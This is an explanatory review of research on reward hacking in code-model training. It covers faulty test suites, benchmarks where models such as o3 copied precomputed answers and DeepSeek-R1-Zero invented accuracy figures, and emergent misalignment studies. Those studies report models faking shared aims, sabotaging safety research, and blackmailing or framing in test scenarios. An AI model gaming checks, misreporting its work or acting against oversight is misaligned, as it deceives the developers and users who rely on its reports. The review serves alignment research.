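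Earlier checks on small samples were inconclusive. Zhang first planned to check 24 false positives by hand, but abandoned that check because 8 of the verdicts depended on quirks of the tests. In a second check, closer inspection overturned 6 of 20 verdicts that a program was wrong. During the full classification, the share of programs classified as wrong fell from 69 to 60 and then to 48 percent as more faults were found in the extended tests. Each revision of the rules could only lower the share, and another might lower it further.

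With this correction, only about 4 percent of all responses were wrong programs that earned reward. These were roughly 9 percent of all wrong programs, which would make J about 0.9. Even random errors at this rate would do little harm, so the small gap in ability doesn't show that more frequent persistent errors would be harmless.

### Selecting old errors or learning new ones

A model can earn false reward because it already writes certain wrong programs that the tests fail to catch, or because it learns during training to write more of them. Zhang calls the first explanation "selection", and the evidence favors it. False positives made up 14.5 percent of rewarded responses in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, a difference within the noise. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on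 one exploit.

Comparison with the untrained model is a more direct test. Without it, a wrong output that keeps recurring at the end of training could easily be mistaken for a learned exploit. Zhang took 11 persistent sources of false positives, sampled programs from three untrained models, and kept the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. For 9 of the 11 sources, these programs gave the typical wrong output at least as often as the false positives from training did. Averaging over the models differently gives 7 of 11.

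GRPO also creates little pressure toward these errors. A false positive and a correct program earn the same reward, so training favors neither when both occur in a group. Wrong programs gain an advantage over correct ones only if every accepted program in the group is a false positive. This happened in 11.9 percent of the groups with at least one accepted program, so there was some pressure toward wrong code.

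But the model had few chances to respond to that pressure. The published counts imply about 800 groups of eight responses per run, so each of the 250 tasks came up only about three times. The trigger "python" was rewarded on every problem, whereas a wrong program that passes three tests is usually rewarded on only one task.

Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models. The table compares the main results.

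| Result | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between leakiness and false positives | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra false positives on leaky tasks, in points | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| False positives that are wrong programs | 48% | 45% | 63% |

The figure of 63 percent for Llama is the least certain, because its false positives received the least checking.

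For these two models, Zhang also preregistered new runs of 800 steps. The share of groups in which every accepted program was a false positive did not grow. The DeepSeek runs could have detected quite a small rise, but the Llama runs had a 63 percent chance of missing a rise of four percentage points. These runs used the same 250 tasks, so each task came up about six times.

Natural errors that a model can exploit on many prompts are more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a language model judge that ended up writing "Thought Process:" in 94 percent of its outputs. In another study, 5 of 10 training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

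### The same suite for training and scoring

The extended tests supplied the reward for the second arm and then scored both arms. If the second arm learned the quirks of those tests, its held-out score would be too high, and the original tests would look more harmful than they are. Because this bias would widen the gap between the arms, the small gap observed is stronger evidence that the original tests did little harm. But the extended tests may also reject some correct programs. The second arm would then miss reward it should have received and could learn less, which would hide some of the harm from the original tests. The second arm is therefore also a corrupted-reward run, with different errors. A third measure, such as expert review of a sample of held-out programs, would show whether the two biases matter.

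The two arms also differ in which tests they use, not only in how many. On 313 of the 378 MBPP tasks, the original and extended suites share no tests, so the experiment replaced the original suite instead of adding to it. Across the three models, 1.25 percent of the responses that the extended tests rewarded in the main runs failed an original test. Zhang rescored the held-out programs of the two replication models, requiring each program to pass both suites. This changed the gap between the arms by at most about 0.1 points and left the overall conclusion unchanged. With either scoring, however, the bound for Llama on the MBPP tasks alone is above the margin. Zhang could not rescore the programs from the main Qwen experiment because they no longer existed.

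A strong language model could replace a faulty test suite as a stand-in for the true reward. In an exploratory study, Zhang had two large models judge programs without running them and measured how often each rated a correct program above a false positive, where guessing would score 50 percent. On programs by the small Qwen model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 89 percent and MiMo-v2.5-Pro 79 percent. On false positives they had written themselves, they scored 62 and 64 percent. They did about equally badly on each other's programs, so the likely reason is that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, not that models favor their own work. However, the two sets of programs differ in other ways, so the drop can't be attributed solely to the strength of the model that wrote them.

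Zhang limits the conclusions to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, runs of 400 steps and short tasks from one family of benchmarks, and says they don't rule out problems in longer runs or larger models. Run length is a concern because in one study surveyed by Gupta and Joshi, a learned judge's reward began to diverge from the true reward only around step 450, though steps are not strictly comparable between studies.

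### Sibling models with and without reinforcement learning

Outside researchers can't rerun the training of large models released by companies with a different reward, so they can only compare models that already exist. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models long tasks involving files, a command line and Python, such as searching server logs or building a data pipeline. The tasks contain shortcuts. In one case, o3 found a file of precomputed answers next to the logs and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented plausible accuracy figures for a model it had not trained.

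The closest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3, which took a shortcut in 0.6 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which did so in 13.9 percent. The gap was similar in all four families of tasks. The two models share an architecture and pretraining, but V3 then learned mainly from supervised examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more reinforcement learning from that of having no supervised examples. R1-Zero also reasons at length before it acts, which gives it more opportunity to notice a shortcut. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational.

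The comparison also doesn't vary whether the training reward was corrupted. R1-Zero may have learned shortcuts from loopholes in its training tasks, or it may have become more persistent at finding any route to a goal, even under a sound reward. Distinguishing these explanations would require matched runs with and without loopholes, as in the experiments with planted loopholes.

Thaman finds a difference in the same direction at three other companies. At OpenAI, the rate rises from 0.9 percent for GPT-4o to 11.8 percent for o3. The Anthropic pair is weaker evidence. Thaman treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 3.9 percent, as the model with more emphasis on reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0 percent, as the one with less. But Sonnet 4.5 is also newer, so the difference could equally reflect better safety training.

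A better-controlled comparison keeps the models fixed and changes the environment. When Thaman removed stray files, protected the grading code and verified intermediate steps, the average rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task success barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. This shows that the shortcuts were not needed to succeed. Because the changes made many shortcuts unavailable, the lower rate doesn't show that the models had become less inclined to take them.

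### The same hacks under different instructions

Reward scores measure a model's behavior on its training tasks, so they can't show whether learning to hack also changes its behavior elsewhere. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They trained models in coding environments with known loopholes. As Jose and Stastny recount, models that learned to hack also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. MacDiarmid and colleagues then told the models in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The models still hacked, but they did not show the wider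 misbehavior.

Training runs with and without this statement can have the same observed reward, the same poor true reward and the same rate of hacking, yet produce models that behave very differently in other situations. Comparing them isolates the effect of the instructions the model is given when training rewards the hack. One plausible explanation is that rewarding a hack also reinforces a general disregard for what developers want, but only when the hack is forbidden.

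Jose and Stastny repeated the comparison on Llama-3.3-70B, with five runs per condition. Their misalignment score averages ten measures. Eight come from simulated conversations that another model conducts and grades. The other two come from scenarios, one in which the model can blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system and one in which it can frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that hacked without the statement scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while models that hacked with it scored about as low as models that never learned to hack.

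The same message did not work when it came from documents. Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic texts that presented hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment score was between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. Part of the increase appeared before reinforcement learning began. A model's stated opinion of hacking is therefore a poor guide to how learning to hack will change it.

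### Whether the prompt hides the problem

The prompt comparison is confounded because developers include the statement during training and leave it out afterwards. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, show that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can tie what a model learns to that prompt, so the behavior doesn't appear without it. The inoculated model may therefore look harmless because the tests lack the prompt, not because the statement made hacking acceptable.

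A placebo prompt, which is also fixed but unrelated to the behavior, can separate these effects. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 study of three models with 6.9 billion parameters, strong inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7 percent to at most 0.3 percent, and prompts that requested the bad behavior reduced it more than placebo prompts did. Some of the protection remained when the prompt was present during testing. The experiment by Jose and Stastny is partly safeguarded because its runs without the statement also had a fixed prompt, which described the possible hacks.

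Even so, some misalignment can remain hidden. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested inoculated models with prompts that resembled their training. The models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved again when given the inoculation prompt, harmless prompts of a similar form, or even prompts with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the training examples came from the model itself or included reasoning. Because these models learned from fixed examples, the effect may differ in size under reinforcement learning. A fair comparison of framings should still test every model with both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble training.

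### Whether hacking reliably leads to wider misbehavior

Attempts to reproduce the original effect in other open models have had mixed results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) reports on four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models usually learned to hack, but wider misbehavior varied greatly between tests and seeds. After training on documents about hacking, one 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65 percent of trials with one seed and 39 percent with another.

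As a control, Golechha and colleagues ran the same training with the loopholes disabled. The 7-billion-parameter model still drifted slightly toward misbehavior, so some of the change came from training in general rather than hacking. They also tried six versions of the prompt, with one run each. The worst results on the blackmail and framing tests came from runs with inoculation prompts, the opposite of what the earlier work would predict. Single runs are weak evidence, though, because results differed so much between seeds.

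The measure of misbehavior also has false positives. Golechha and colleagues found that the original graders had counted garbled text, confusion and philosophical discussion as misaligned, and replaced them with a stricter grader. Studies that use different graders may therefore disagree even if their models behave alike.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov used no prior documents or hints and found almost no wider effect. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on many different coding environments with loopholes that the models had to discover for themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, and both models also hacked more often in some new environments. But their scores stayed near zero on the six tests from the Anthropic study, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitoring scenario, as it had before training.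 Both models do become broadly misaligned after supervised training on bad examples.

The difference may lie in how a model finds out about the hacks. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that documents about reward hacking lead a model to treat it as a single trait with bad associations. Documents can't be the whole explanation, because Llama also became misaligned in the runs with only a prompt, but that prompt also described the hacks. Other possible reasons are the greater variety of hacks, the choice of models and the training settings. Training the same model in the same environments, with and without a description of the hacks, would test the first explanation directly.

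Yudelson and Ivanov also tried the reverse of inoculation by using a prompt that condemned hacking in the strongest terms. Hacking fell, then recovered, and the model showed no wider misbehavior. They introduced this prompt only after the model had learned to hack, and trained for about 50 more steps, so the model may have been repeating a habit. The new instruction never appeared in its reasoning. Including the prohibition from the first training step would better test whether breaking an explicit rule changes what the model learns.
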